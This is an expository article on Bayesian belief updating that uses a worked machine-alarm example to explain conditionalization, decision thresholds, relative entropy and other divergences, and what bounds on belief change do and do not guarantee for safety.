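# Measuring and Limiting Belief Change in Bayesian Agents

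## Beliefs, evidence and Bayes's rule

A Bayesian agent holds its beliefs as probabilities and revises them by a fixed rule, Bayes's rule, when it receives evidence. The agent may be a person, a piece of software or an idealised reasoner in a philosophy paper. The rule goes back to Thomas Bayes, a British cleric whose essay on the doctrine of chances appeared in the 1760s, after his death. It is now central to much of statistics and to the philosophical study of evidence. One can ask how far a revision moved the agent's beliefs, how far the evidence could have moved them, and whether limiting such movement would make the agent any safer. The usual measure of how far beliefs moved is relative entropy, a single number that compares the probabilities before and after the revision.

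### From prior to posterior

Most Bayesians accept two core norms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*. First, an agent's degrees of belief, or credences, must follow the rules of probability: none is negative, credences in mutually exclusive possibilities add, and credences across all the possibilities sum to 1. Second, when the agent learns something, it must conditionalize. It sets its credence in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then multiplies the remaining credences by a common factor so that they sum to 1 again. The factor is the same for each because evidence that holds in two possibilities doesn't distinguish between them, so an agent that thought one twice as likely as the other should still think so.

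Suppose an agent is in charge of a machine and has three hypotheses, exactly one of which is true: the machine is safe, worn or dangerous. Before seeing any evidence, the agent assigns these hypotheses probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, which together make up its prior. The machine has an unreliable alarm that sounds with probability 0.1 if the machine is safe, 0.5 if it is worn and 0.9 if it is dangerous. Each of these figures is a likelihood, the probability of the observed evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Likelihoods need not sum to 1 (here they sum to 1.5), because each is conditional on a different hypothesis.

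The machine can be in three conditions, and the alarm can sound or stay silent in each, which makes six possibilities. The agent's probability for "safe, and the alarm sounds" is 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.09. For "worn, and the alarm sounds" it is 0.045, and for "dangerous, and the alarm sounds" it is 0.009. When the alarm sounds, the probabilities of the three silent possibilities drop to zero. The other three probabilities sum to 0.144, which was the agent's total probability for an alarm, so the agent divides each of them by 0.144 so that they sum to 1. The result is the posterior, the agent's probabilities after it has taken account of the evidence.

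| | Safe | Worn | Dangerous | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Likelihood of an alarm | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.009 | 0.144 |
| **Posterior after an alarm** | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| Likelihood of silence | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | |
| Prior × likelihood | 0.81 | 0.045 | 0.001 | 0.856 |
| **Posterior after silence** | 0.946 | 0.053 | 0.001 | 1 |

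Bayes's rule puts this arithmetic in one line. For a hypothesis h and evidence e,

p(h | e) = p(h) × p(e | h) / p(e),

where p(h) is the prior, p(e | h) the likelihood, p(h | e) the posterior, and p(e) the sum of prior times likelihood over all the hypotheses.

The machine is probably safe even after an alarm. Safe machines seldom set off the alarm, but they are so common that they account for five in eight alarms. The alarm raises the probability of danger more than sixfold, but only to one in sixteen.

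"Updating" has a narrower meaning in some related work. Logicians who study belief change call it revision when new information corrects beliefs about a fixed world, and update when the world itself has changed. *Selective Credibility-Limited Belief Update* (2026) starts from this distinction. In these terms, the response to the alarm is revision, because the machine is in the same condition before and after it sounds, though Bayesians still call the step updating.

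### Odds

The same calculation is quicker in odds. Orloff and Bloom, in *Bayesian Updating*, define the odds of one event against another as the ratio of their probabilities. If only one event is named, the odds compare it with its not occurring. The prior odds of safe to worn to dangerous are 90 : 9 : 1, and the likelihoods of an alarm are in the ratio 1 : 5 : 9. Multiplying term by term gives 90 : 45 : 9, or 10 : 5 : 1, and dividing by the sum, 16, gives the same probabilities as before: 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.0625. *Bayes' rule & KL divergence*, from Bayes, Bits & Brains, teaches this method with a detective who thinks a coin is twice as likely to be fair as biased. Heads is twice as probable on the fair coin, so one toss that lands heads raises her odds that the coin is fair from 2 : 1 to 4 : 1, or from about 67% to 80%.

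We multiply the odds again for each new piece of evidence. If the alarm sounds a second time, and the two soundings are independent given the machine's condition, the odds become 10 : 25 : 9. The probabilities are then about 0.23, 0.57 and 0.20, so "worn" is now more probable than "safe".

Odds also show which part of the result depends on the prior. An alarm is nine times as probable from a dangerous machine as from a safe one, and this likelihood ratio is the same for every agent that agrees on how the alarm works. The alarm also raises the odds of danger against everything else from 1 : 99 to 1 : 15, but that factor of 6.6 depends on how the agent divides its prior probability of "not dangerous" between safe and worn. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) sets out the biostatistician Richard Royall's case that science should measure evidence by likelihood ratios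 alone, because priors are often unknown or personal. That may be right for reporting an experiment, but an agent that has to decide what to do about the machine needs the posterior, and therefore a prior.

Bayesians disagree about where priors should come from. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the laws of probability, while objective Bayesians add further norms, such as spreading credence evenly over the possibilities when there is no reason to favour one. The priors of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 are stipulated here, though they could come from maintenance records.

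The agent may also be unsure what it heard. Plain conditionalization treats the evidence as certain, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought too dogmatic for much of what we perceive. His more general rule takes a weighted average of the two posteriors in the table. If a faint noise leaves the agent 80% sure that the alarm sounded, its new probability for each hypothesis is 0.8 times the posterior after an alarm plus 0.2 times the posterior after silence. This gives about 0.69 for safe, 0.26 for worn and 0.05 for dangerous.

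### What the agent does

Beliefs matter to safety mostly because of the acts they lead to. Bayesian decision theory covers both beliefs and acts. Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesianism*, describes it as a mathematical model of reasoning and decision-making under uncertainty. The standard method is to weight each act's possible payoffs by the agent's probabilities, add them up, and choose the act with the highest total.

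Suppose the agent can either run the machine or stop it. Running it has a payoff of +1 if the machine is safe, 0 if it is worn and −20 if it is dangerous. Stopping it has a payoff of 0 in every case. Under the prior, the expected payoff of running is 0.90 × 1 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × (−20) = 0.70, so the agent runs the machine. After an alarm, the expected payoff of running is 0.625 − 1.25 = −0.625, so the agent stops the machine. After silence, it is about 0.92, so the agent keeps the machine running.

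Given the payoffs, running the machine is better than stopping it exactly when the machine is more than 20 times as likely to be safe as to be dangerous. (The probability of "worn" drops out because both acts have a payoff of zero in that case.) The ratio starts at 90, falls to 10 after an alarm and rises to 810 after silence. An alarm always divides the ratio by nine, so an agent that began with a ratio above 180 would update correctly and still run the machine. Two agents who agree on everything about the alarm can therefore act differently when it sounds, because they began with different ratios.

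The alarm is worth having for this agent. If the agent ran the machine regardless of the alarm, its expected value would be 0.70 and the probability of running a dangerous machine would be 0.01. If it stops whenever the alarm sounds, its expected value rises to 0.79 and that probability falls to 0.001.

### Belief, distribution and act

The question "How much did the alarm change?" is ambiguous because it could refer to the agent's belief in one hypothesis, its whole distribution over the three hypotheses, or its choice of act. The alarm can change some of these without changing others.

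Even for a single hypothesis, a change in belief can be measured as a difference or as a ratio. The alarm raises the probability of "worn" by 0.2225, to about 3.5 times its earlier value, and that of "dangerous" by only 0.0525, but to 6.25 times its earlier value. "Worn" therefore gains more by difference, and "dangerous" gains more by ratio. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayes's theorem, the common measures of support agree about which of two pieces of evidence favours a given hypothesis more, but can disagree about which of two hypotheses a given piece of evidence favours more. Someone who worries about rare disasters will probably care about the ratio, because a tiny probability can grow several times over while the difference stays small.

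Someone who tracks only one hypothesis can also miss a change in belief. Suppose the alarm is replaced with a vibration sensor that trips with probability 0.09 if the machine is safe, 0.04 if it is worn and 0.54 if it is dangerous. When the sensor trips, the posterior is 0.90 for safe, 0.04 for worn and 0.06 for dangerous. The agent is as confident as before that the machine is safe, but some probability has moved from "worn" to "dangerous". This lowers the expected payoff of running the machine from 0.70 to −0.30, so the agent should stop.

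The size of a change in the distribution also does not determine whether the act changes. An agent that assigns probabilities of 0.90 to "safe", 0.056 to "worn" and 0.044 to "dangerous" runs the machine, because running has an expected payoff of 0.02. If 0.002 moves from "worn" to "dangerous", the expected payoff falls to −0.02 and the agent stops the machine. The second alarm described earlier causes a much larger change, lowering the probability of "safe" from 0.625 to about 0.23, but the agent keeps the machine off, as it did before the alarm.

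At the threshold, the two acts have nearly the same expected payoff, so an agent that flips between them barely changes the payoff it expects. The actual payoff can change much more, because if the machine is dangerous, running it and stopping it differ by 20, whatever the agent believed.

### What "safe updating" could mean

The phrase "safe updating" seems to have no single accepted definition, but it has at least three sensible readings. It could mean bounded change, where no piece of evidence may move the agent's beliefs by more than a set amount, on some measure. It could mean reversible change, so that the agent can return to 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 if it learns that the alarm had a loose wire. Or it could mean change that does not raise the chance of harm. Published work offers measures of belief change, bounds on it, and several kinds of safety guarantee, but there seems to be no established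 theory that connects them.

*A Closed-Form Upper Bound for Admissible Learning-Rate Steps in Belief-Space Dynamics* (Li and Li, 2026) offers an example close to the first reading. Li and Li call a step in belief space admissible if it is contractive, meaning that it brings two different starting beliefs closer together, as measured by relative entropy. From this they derive a largest permitted step size. Their update is a gradient step toward a target distribution, not Bayes's rule, and the bound holds only in a simplified local model, so it is little help in judging whether the alarm's effect on the agent is acceptable.

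A limit on the size of a change does not restrict its direction. *MMLA* (2026), a proposal for learning systems with a memory, bounds how far a system's behaviour can drift over a series of small updates, but warns that "a small harmful change is still harmful". It also lists a specified harm and a means of rollback among the requirements for safety, which brings in the other two readings.

The third reading makes sense only if it concerns the chance of harm once the agent has acted, not the agent's estimate of danger beforehand. The alarm raises that estimate from 0.01 to 0.0625, which leads the agent to stop the machine. A rule that forbade the agent to raise its estimate would keep the machine running and make actual harm more likely. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*. They look for a bound on the probability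 that an AI system's action would violate a safety specification, so that a guardrail could check the bound before the action goes ahead. In *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a controller for an underwater robot among moving obstacles. The controller accepts a belief only if the probability of a safety violation stays under a level the user picks, and it alters the robot's course to keep the probability under that level. If the same rule were applied to the machine with a level of 0.05, the agent could run it on the prior but not after an alarm.

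Statisticians already use the word "safe" in another sense. Grünwald (2016), in *Safe Probability*, calls a distribution safe for a prediction task if its predictions turn out about as good as it leads its user to expect, even when the distribution is wrong. Suppose the agent knew that 90% of machines are safe, 9% worn and 1% dangerous, but had no idea how the alarm worked. If it ignored the alarm and kept its prior, it would expect 0.70 from running the machine and would get 0.70 on average, whatever the alarm's true reliability. This is safe in Grünwald's sense, although a better-informed agent would do better. The guarantee can fail if the payoffs depend on whether the alarm sounds.

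## Relative entropy as the size of a belief change

A limit on belief change needs a number to limit. The alarm moved three probabilities at once, one down and two up, and relative entropy combines these movements into a single figure. For each hypothesis, we take the logarithm of the factor by which its probability grew or shrank. We then average the logarithms, with the posterior probabilities as weights:

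D(posterior || prior) = Σ p(h | e) × ln [ p(h | e) / p(h) ],

where Σ means the sum over all the hypotheses. Many authors call this quantity the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who published it in 1951. It is zero if the evidence leaves every probability where it was, and positive otherwise.

Natural logarithms give the result in nats, and logarithms to base 2 give it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits. If evidence rules out hypotheses that held half of an agent's prior probability and leaves the rest in their old proportions, every surviving hypothesis doubles in probability, so the change is one bit, or about 0.69 nats.

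| After an alarm | Safe | Worn | Dangerous | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Posterior | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 1 |
| ln (posterior / prior) | −0.365 | 1.245 | 1.833 | |
| Posterior × ln (posterior / prior) | −0.228 | 0.389 | 0.115 | **0.276** |
| Prior × ln (prior / posterior) | 0.328 | −0.112 | −0.018 | **0.198** |

The alarm therefore changes the agent's beliefs by 0.276 nats, or about 0.40 bits. The same sum for silence is 0.017 nats, roughly a sixteenth as much, since the agent expected silence and so learned little from it.

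The probability of "dangerous" grew by the largest factor, but it contributes less to the relative entropy than "worn" does because its posterior probability is only one in sixteen. The vibration sensor also made the agent stop the machine, but it changed the agent's beliefs by only 0.075 nats, about a quarter as much as the alarm did.

### Which distribution comes first

Relative entropy is not symmetric. Swapping the prior and posterior makes the formula average over the prior instead, which gives 0.198 nats for the alarm. D(posterior || prior) weights the hypotheses by the agent's new opinion, so the gain in "worn" dominates, while D(prior || posterior) weights them by the old opinion, so the loss in "safe" dominates. Neither direction always gives the larger value. For silence, the reversed figure is 0.025 nats, compared with 0.017 in the original direction.

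When evidence rules out a hypothesis, D(posterior || prior) stays finite but D(prior || posterior) becomes infinite. Suppose a reliable inspector reports that the machine is not safe, without saying what is wrong with it. The posterior is 0 for safe, 0.9 for worn and 0.1 for dangerous. D(posterior || prior) is ln 10, or 2.303 nats, because the probabilities of both surviving hypotheses have grown tenfold. D(prior || posterior) is infinite, because the agent gave probability 0.90 to a hypothesis that now has probability 0. Evidence often rules out hypotheses, and a measure that is infinite each time would be a poor measure of ordinary belief change, which is one practical reason to put the posterior first.

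Other tasks call for their own choice of direction. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind chatbots, update their beliefs as Bayes's rule requires. The study compares a model's beliefs with those of an oracle that follows the rule, averaging over the oracle's distribution. This heavily penalises a model that too early gives very little probability to a hypothesis the oracle still rates as plausible. The reverse direction would penalise a model for keeping substantial probability on hypotheses the oracle has all but ruled out, which the researchers consider a lesser fault in scientific work. Someone monitoring the model for danger might agree, since it is worse to dismiss a danger too early than to consider it for too long.

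### Surprise at the evidence

People often run together two ideas: how surprising some evidence is and how much it changes one's mind. Bayes's rule gives an exact relation between them. It can be rearranged to read

p(h | e) / p(h) = p(e | h) / p(e).

Take the logarithm of both sides and average over the posterior. The left side becomes the relative entropy. On the right, ln p(e) is the same for every hypothesis, so averaging does not affect it. Moving the terms around gives

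−ln p(e) = D(posterior || prior) − E[ln p(e | h)],

where E stands for the average under the posterior. The left side is the usual measure of how surprising the evidence was, and it grows as the evidence becomes less probable.

For the alarm, the surprise is −ln 0.144, or 1.938. The posterior average of the log-likelihoods is 0.625 × ln 0.1 + 0.3125 × ln 0.5 + 0.0625 × ln 0.9, or −1.662. The identity holds, since the relative entropy of 0.276 plus 1.662 equals 1.938. The 1.662 is the surprise that would remain, on average, if the agent knew the machine's condition. About a seventh of the alarm's surprise therefore corresponds to the change in the agent's beliefs, and the rest is due to chance.

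An observation can be very improbable and still change no beliefs. Suppose each alarm comes with a random six-digit code, and all million codes are equally likely whatever the machine's condition. The code adds 13.8 nats of surprise, seven times as much as the alarm. But it has the same likelihood under every hypothesis, so all 13.8 nats go into the second term and the belief change stays at 0.276 nats. Itti and Baldi make the same point against systems that look for outliers in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*. If there are only two hypotheses and the data are very improbable under both, an outlier detector will raise a false alarm over data that do not help to choose between them.

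Surprise and belief change are equal when the evidence only rules hypotheses out. Each remaining hypothesis then has a likelihood of 1, whose logarithm is zero, so the second term disappears. This is true of the inspector's report, which had a prior probability of 0.10, so both the surprise and the belief change are −ln 0.10 = 2.303 nats. For evidence with a definite probability, like an alarm or a report, the belief change cannot exceed the surprise, because the logarithm of a likelihood is never above zero.

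### Hypotheses with no prior probability

The formula needs a convention for zero probabilities. Baez and Fritz (2014), in *A Bayesian Characterization of Relative Entropy*, count a term as zero when both the prior and the posterior are zero, and as infinite when only the prior is zero. The sum is therefore infinite if any hypothesis goes from zero probability to a positive one, however small.

An agent that follows Bayes's rule never gets an infinite value, because the rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a prior of zero stays zero. An infinite value means that the belief changed in some other way. Perhaps the agent has only now thought of sabotage, a fourth hypothesis to which it had given no probability. Duersch and Catanach (2020), in *Generalizing Information to the Evolution of Rational Belief*, interpret the infinite value to mean that no finite amount of data can restore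 belief in something an agent has strictly excluded. They link this to what the statistician Dennis Lindley called Cromwell's rule, the advice to exclude a possibility only if it is logically false.

Relative entropy approaches infinity slowly as the prior shrinks toward zero, though. If the prior for "dangerous" had been one in a million and the posterior still 0.0625, the hypothesis would have contributed 0.69 nats to the sum. With a prior of one in a trillion, it would have contributed 1.55 nats. A ceiling of two nats would therefore allow a hypothesis to rise from one in a trillion to one in sixteen if the other probabilities barely changed.

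### The theorem of Baez and Fritz

There are many ways to compare two distributions, so the choice of relative entropy needs justification. One way to justify it is to list properties that a measure ought to have and prove that only relative entropy has them all.

Baez and Fritz consider a system with finitely many states and a measurement that turns each state into a reading. Someone who sees only the reading has a guess about the state behind it, in the form of probabilities for the states that could have produced that reading. If we combine this guess with the true frequencies of the readings, we get a distribution over the states, which serves as the prior. The theorem concerns measures of how far this prior is from the true distribution. It allows values from zero to infinity and sets four conditions:

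- If another measurement then reads only the output of the first, the value for the two together is the sum of their separate values.
- The value is zero when the guess reproduces the true distribution.
- If a coin toss decides which of two measurements takes place, the value is the average of the two separate values, weighted by the probabilities of the coin.
- If a series of cases approaches a limit, the value may suddenly drop at the limit but may not suddenly rise. Mathematicians call this lower semicontinuity.

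Baez and Fritz prove that every measure that meets these conditions is relative entropy times a constant. The constant sets the unit, except in the degenerate cases where it is zero or infinity.

The alarm illustrates the sum in the first condition. Suppose the posterior after the alarm is the true distribution, and a gauge shows only "fine" or "faulty", where "faulty" covers both worn and dangerous machines. Using the prior's 9 to 1 ratio of worn to dangerous as the guess about a faulty machine contributes 0.008 nats to the total. Using the prior's 90% as the guess for how often the gauge shows "fine" contributes another 0.268, which gives the 0.276 in the table. Nearly all of the alarm's effect was therefore to move probability from "safe" to the two faults, and very little was to change the balance between them.

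A sceptic can reject several of these conditions. The coin-toss condition builds in averaging, and someone who wants protection against the worst case has no reason to accept it. The additivity condition simplifies the accounting, but many useful distances don't satisfy it. Baez and Fritz show that without semicontinuity, the other conditions also admit a crude measure that is zero when the two distributions allow exactly the same states and infinite when they do not. By that measure, the alarm changes nothing and the inspector's report changes beliefs infinitely. Baez and Fritz wrote their own proof because they found a gap in an earlier argument by the mathematician Dénes Petz, which used a weaker condition in place of semicontinuity.

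The restriction to finitely many states matters less, because *A Categorical Characterization of Relative Entropy on Standard Borel Spaces* (Gagné and Panangaden, 2018) extends the result to a much wider class of spaces, which includes the real line. A more serious worry is that the theorem compares a prior with the truth. An agent that has just heard an alarm has only its posterior to use in place of the truth, and the posterior may be wrong.

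### Information as change in belief

Duersch and Catanach deal with this worry by separating two roles that the posterior plays in the usual formula. It is the belief at which the agent has arrived, and it also supplies the weights for the average. They give the second job to a distribution of its own, which they call the view of expectation. It should be the best-justified belief available at the time of the calculation. The information in a move from belief p to belief q, in the view r, is then

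Σ r(h) × ln [ q(h) / p(h) ],

up to a choice of unit. Four postulates lead to this formula. The measure must be an average, under r, of some function of the three probabilities. It must add up over independent matters. It must be zero if belief does not change, whatever the view. And a move from any prior to r, in the view of r itself, must never have a negative value. When r is the posterior, the formula reduces to relative entropy.

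Duersch and Catanach's motivating case was a program that classifies images of handwritten digits. They mislabeled some test images and then corrected the labels. The relative entropy from a uniform starting belief to the program's prediction was the same before and after the correction, because neither distribution depends on the label, so it could not show whether the prediction was any good.

The separate view also explains why the changes from repeated alarms don't add up. The first alarm changes the agent's beliefs by 0.276 nats and the second by 0.352, a total of 0.628, but the relative entropy from the original prior to the belief after both alarms is 1.352 nats. The first figure is weighted by the belief after the first alarm, while the second figure and the 1.352 are weighted by the belief after both. If we use the belief after both alarms as the view throughout, the first alarm's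 change is 0.999 nats and the second's is 0.352, which sum to 1.352 up to rounding. The additivity in Baez and Fritz's theorem does not apply here because it concerns levels of detail within a single comparison.

So the value of an old piece of evidence changes as the agent learns more. If an inspection later proves that the machine is dangerous, the first alarm was worth 1.833 nats. If the inspection proves that the machine is safe, the alarm was worth −0.365 nats, because it led the agent away from the truth. A limit on each update can also allow a much larger total change. A ceiling of 0.4 nats per update would have allowed both alarms, and the agent would have ended up 1.352 nats from where it started.

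Duersch and Catanach distinguish information in this sense from a reduction in uncertainty, which Lindley's earlier measure quantifies. Entropy, the average of −ln p(h) under the agent's own probabilities, is the standard measure of uncertainty. The alarm gives the agent information but makes it less certain, raising its entropy from 0.358 to 0.831 nats, so Lindley's measure is −0.473 nats.

The first postulate is the one to question, because it makes the measure an average from the start. Duersch and Catanach acknowledge that it excludes the wider families of divergences that the mathematicians Alfréd Rényi and Imre Csiszár obtained from weaker assumptions. Duersch and Catanach also suspect that changing the first or second postulate would lead to other compelling theories. Together, the two theorems make a good case for using relative entropy to measure average change, but they don't show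 why a safety limit should apply to the average.

### Bayesian surprise in experiments

Itti and Baldi called the relative entropy from prior to posterior "Bayesian surprise", a slightly unfortunate name because surprise and belief change are different. They also proposed a unit, the "wow", for a doubling of a hypothesis's probability. One wow equals one bit, so the alarm scores 0.40 wows. They present their definition as the only consistent one, but their argument supports only comparing the posterior with the prior. They choose relative entropy for its convenient mathematical properties.

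Itti and Baldi tested whether people look at surprising things. They tracked the eyes of eight people watching clips from a set of 50, which included street scenes, video games and television, and analysed 10,192 jumps of gaze. They also ran the clips through six computer programs, each of which scored every point on the screen for a property such as motion, contrast or Bayesian surprise. A program did well if its scores at the points where people were about to look differed clearly from its scores at random points.

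Bayesian surprise predicted gaze best, nearly 20% better than the next-best measure, which detected outliers. About 72% of jumps in gaze landed on places that were more surprising than average, rising to 84% for places that all four viewers of a clip chose at the same moment. Surprise differs from outlier detection in that a light that keeps blinking continues to stand out from its background but is surprising only at first. However, surprise was computed from the beliefs of simple statistical models of small image patches. Because the experiment did not measure the viewers' beliefs, it shows that Bayesian surprise predicts gaze but leaves open whether changes in people's own beliefs direct their eyes.

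Bayesian surprise tends to fade as an agent gathers data, and this can be a weakness. *Mutual Information Surprise* (2025) warns that an observer with a lot of data becomes "stubborn", so Bayesian surprise may miss rare but meaningful anomalies. Suppose the machine's alarm stays silent on ten independent occasions and then sounds. The agent is already so confident the machine is safe that the alarm changes its beliefs by only 0.001 nats, even though the alarm is less probable than it would have been at the start (a surprisal of 2.30 nats against 1.94). That is the right response if the machine's condition never changes. But real machines wear out, and an agent with no hypothesis for wear would hardly react to the first sign of it.

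*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian surprise to steer automated research. In its system, an LLM proposes hypotheses about a dataset, writes code to test them and uses the results to decide what to try next. To estimate the LLM's belief in a hypothesis, the system asks it many times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the test results, and turns the counts of "true" answers into a prior and a posterior. A result counts as surprising if the average belief crosses 0.5. If the LLM answered "true" 8 times out of 10 beforehand and once out of 10 afterwards, the average would fall from 0.75 to about 0.45, and the result would count as surprising.

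With a budget of 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, the system found 5–29% more surprising results than other search strategies. People with postgraduate training in science or engineering then judged 1,620 hypotheses from four versions of the system, each with a different reward. They found 67% of the hypotheses from the Bayesian-surprise version surprising, compared with 11% from the version whose reward came from asking the model whether it was surprised. We can learn little about relative entropy itself from this gap, because the paper defines the reward to depend only on the crossing, regardless of the number of nats.

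The system also measured every change from the same starting point. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, point out that it asked for the model's prior each time without telling the model what earlier tests had found, so a result that followed from previous discoveries could count as surprising again. An agent would make the same mistake if it compared its belief after the second alarm with its original prior and attributed all 1.352 nats to the second alarm. When the researchers showed the model the most relevant earlier findings before asking for its prior, the number of surprising results fell by about 37%. Neuroscientists and social scientists who checked samples judged that earlier findings already bore on 25–30% of the supposed surprises.

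Correcting the reward alone did not improve the search. The researchers also had to filter out hypotheses that earlier findings had already settled and favour those unlike anything tested before, which together raised the yield of surprising results by about 31% on average. For this work they replaced relative entropy with the difference in average belief, using a threshold of 0.3, because the difference was simpler and easier to interpret.

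## Other measures of belief change and what each guarantees

Relative entropy is an average, so it can stay small while an improbable hypothesis becomes many times more probable. Five other measures weigh such changes differently. For each one, we ask how probable a bad event can become, and how much the expected payoff of an act can change, if an update changes the agent's beliefs by at most B by that measure.

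### Five more measures

In these definitions, p is the prior and q is the posterior.

- Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q give to any one event. It equals half the sum of |q(h) − p(h)| over the hypotheses.
- Hellinger distance is the square root of 1 − Σ √(p(h) × q(h)).
- Chi-squared divergence is Σ (q(h) − p(h))² / p(h).
- Max-divergence is ln max q(h)/p(h), the logarithm of the largest factor by which any hypothesis's probability has grown.
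- Odds-ratio distance is ln max q(h)/p(h) − ln min q(h)/p(h).

When the alarm sounds, the probability of "not safe" rises from 0.10 to 0.375. No event's probability changes more, so the total variation is 0.275. The probability of "dangerous" grows by the largest factor, 6.25, so the max-divergence is ln 6.25, or 1.833. The probability of "safe" is multiplied by the smallest factor, 0.694. Dividing 6.25 by 0.694 gives 9, so the odds-ratio distance is ln 9, or 2.197.

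| | Alarm | Silence | Vibration sensor trips | Inspector reports "not safe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.275 | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.900 |
| Hellinger distance | 0.239 | 0.070 | 0.125 | 0.827 |
| Relative entropy | 0.276 | 0.017 | 0.075 | 2.303 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 0.910 | 0.026 | 0.278 | 9.000 |
| Max-divergence | 1.833 | 0.050 | 1.792 | 2.303 |
| Odds-ratio distance | 2.197 | 2.197 | 2.603 | infinite |

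The measures rank updates by size differently. Total variation ranks the vibration sensor barely above silence, although the sensor makes the agent stop the machine and silence does not. Odds-ratio distance ranks the sensor above the alarm and gives the alarm and silence the same value. Bayes's rule multiplies the ratio of two hypotheses' probabilities by the ratio of their likelihoods, so the odds-ratio distance from prior to posterior is the logarithm of the ratio of the largest likelihood to the smallest, for any prior that excludes no hypothesis. The alarm and silence have the same distance because this ratio is 0.9 to 0.1 for both.

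Relative entropy, total variation, chi-squared divergence and the square of Hellinger distance belong to one family, the f-divergences, which add up one term for each hypothesis. Sason and Verdú (2015), in *Bounds Among f-Divergences*, collect many of the known inequalities between them. Their total variation is twice the one defined here, which can mislead a reader comparing formulas. Max-divergence and odds-ratio distance depend only on the extreme ratios, so they are not sums of this kind.

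None of the six measures can grow when we merge hypotheses. Nielsen (2021), in *Hilbert's simplex distance*, shows this for odds-ratio distance, which mathematicians call Hilbert's metric. If we merge "worn" and "dangerous" into "faulty", the alarm's odds-ratio distance falls from 2.197 to 1.686. We can treat any event and its opposite as two groups of merged hypotheses. So if a whole update stays within a limit, the change in each event's probability does too, and we can work out the worst case for an event from its probability before and after the update.

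### From total variation to payoffs

A limit of B on total variation gives the simplest guarantee. An event with prior probability p ends with probability at most p + B. An update moves probability from some hypotheses to others, and the total variation is the amount moved. At worst, all of it moves from the hypothesis where an act has its highest payoff to the one where it has its lowest, so the act's expected payoff changes by at most B times the range of its payoffs.

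The payoff from running the machine lies between −20 and +1, a range of 21. After the alarm, the bound on the change in expected payoff is 21 × 0.275, or about 5.8. The actual fall was only 1.325, because most of the probability that left "safe" moved to "worn", where the payoff is only slightly lower. For the vibration sensor, the bound is 1.05 and the actual fall was 1.00.

Relative entropy bounds the change in expected payoff through total variation, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most √(D/2), where D is the relative entropy in nats. A limit of B nats therefore keeps the change in expected payoff within √(B/2) times the payoff range. For the alarm, √(0.276/2) is 0.371, so the bound is 7.8. According to Sason and Verdú, the inequality does not appear in the work by Mark Pinsker to which people usually trace it. Imre Csiszár and Solomon Kullback proved it, and combining two of Pinsker's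 own bounds gives only a much weaker version.

The square root makes small limits less strict than they look. A limit of 0.01 nats still allows a total variation of up to 0.07, and reducing that to a tenth requires a limit a hundred times smaller. At 2 nats and above, Pinsker's inequality gives no information, because total variation never exceeds 1. Sason and Verdú list another upper bound on total variation, √(1 − e^(−D)), that is still informative in this range. For the inspector's report, it gives 0.949, and the true value is 0.9.

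In general, a limit on total variation does not limit relative entropy. If a hypothesis's probability rises from zero to 0.001, this adds 0.001 to the total variation but makes the relative entropy infinite. A limit on total variation does bound relative entropy if the prior gives every hypothesis at least some minimum probability, but the bound is often very loose. For the alarm, the bound is about 30 nats, while the actual relative entropy is 0.276 nats.

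These bounds concern the payoff of a fixed act. An agent with mistaken beliefs may also choose the wrong act. If its beliefs differ from the correct ones by a total variation distance of B, it may overrate the act it chooses by B times the range of payoffs and underrate the best act by as much, so it can lose up to 2B times the range in one decision.

The losses mount up if the agent acts repeatedly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, study an agent that earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future by a factor γ per step. If its model of the environment has an error of at most ε, they find that it can lose up to

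2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)).

If two forecasts differ by at most ε in total variation at each step, we can pair them so that they agree on the first t observations with probability at least (1 − ε)^t. The expected earnings at that point differ by at most 1 − (1 − ε)^t. The formula is the discounted sum of these differences, doubled because the agent may misjudge two plans. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the loss is at most 1.65 out of an attainable 10. With γ = 0.99 and the same error, the bound is 99.5 out of 100, so a 1% error guarantees almost nothing for an agent that looks far ahead. Tětek and colleagues also show that the ability to rewrite itself does not increase the agent's loss here, but if an agent chooses its acts imperfectly, that ability can make its loss grow exponentially.

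### A rare catastrophe

Suppose the agent gives a catastrophe a probability of one in a million, and new evidence raises this to one in a thousand. If nothing else changes except that the other probabilities shrink in proportion, the relative entropy is

0.001 × ln(0.001/0.000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.999999) = 0.0069 − 0.0010 = 0.0059 nats.

The catastrophe has become a thousand times more likely, but the measured belief change is only about a third of the 0.017 nats from the alarm's silence. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of a million units, the expected loss has risen from 1 unit to 1,000.

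Now suppose the agent has a limit of B nats per update. An event with a prior probability of p can rise at most to the value x that solves

x ln(x/p) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − p)) = B.

With p at one in a million and B at 1 nat, x is about 0.095, so the limit would let the agent raise its probability of a catastrophe from one in a million to 9.5% in a single update. The evidence would have to be about 105,000 times as probable in a catastrophe as otherwise. The agent ought to make this update if the evidence is sound, but the limit would also allow it if the evidence came from a fault or a forgery.

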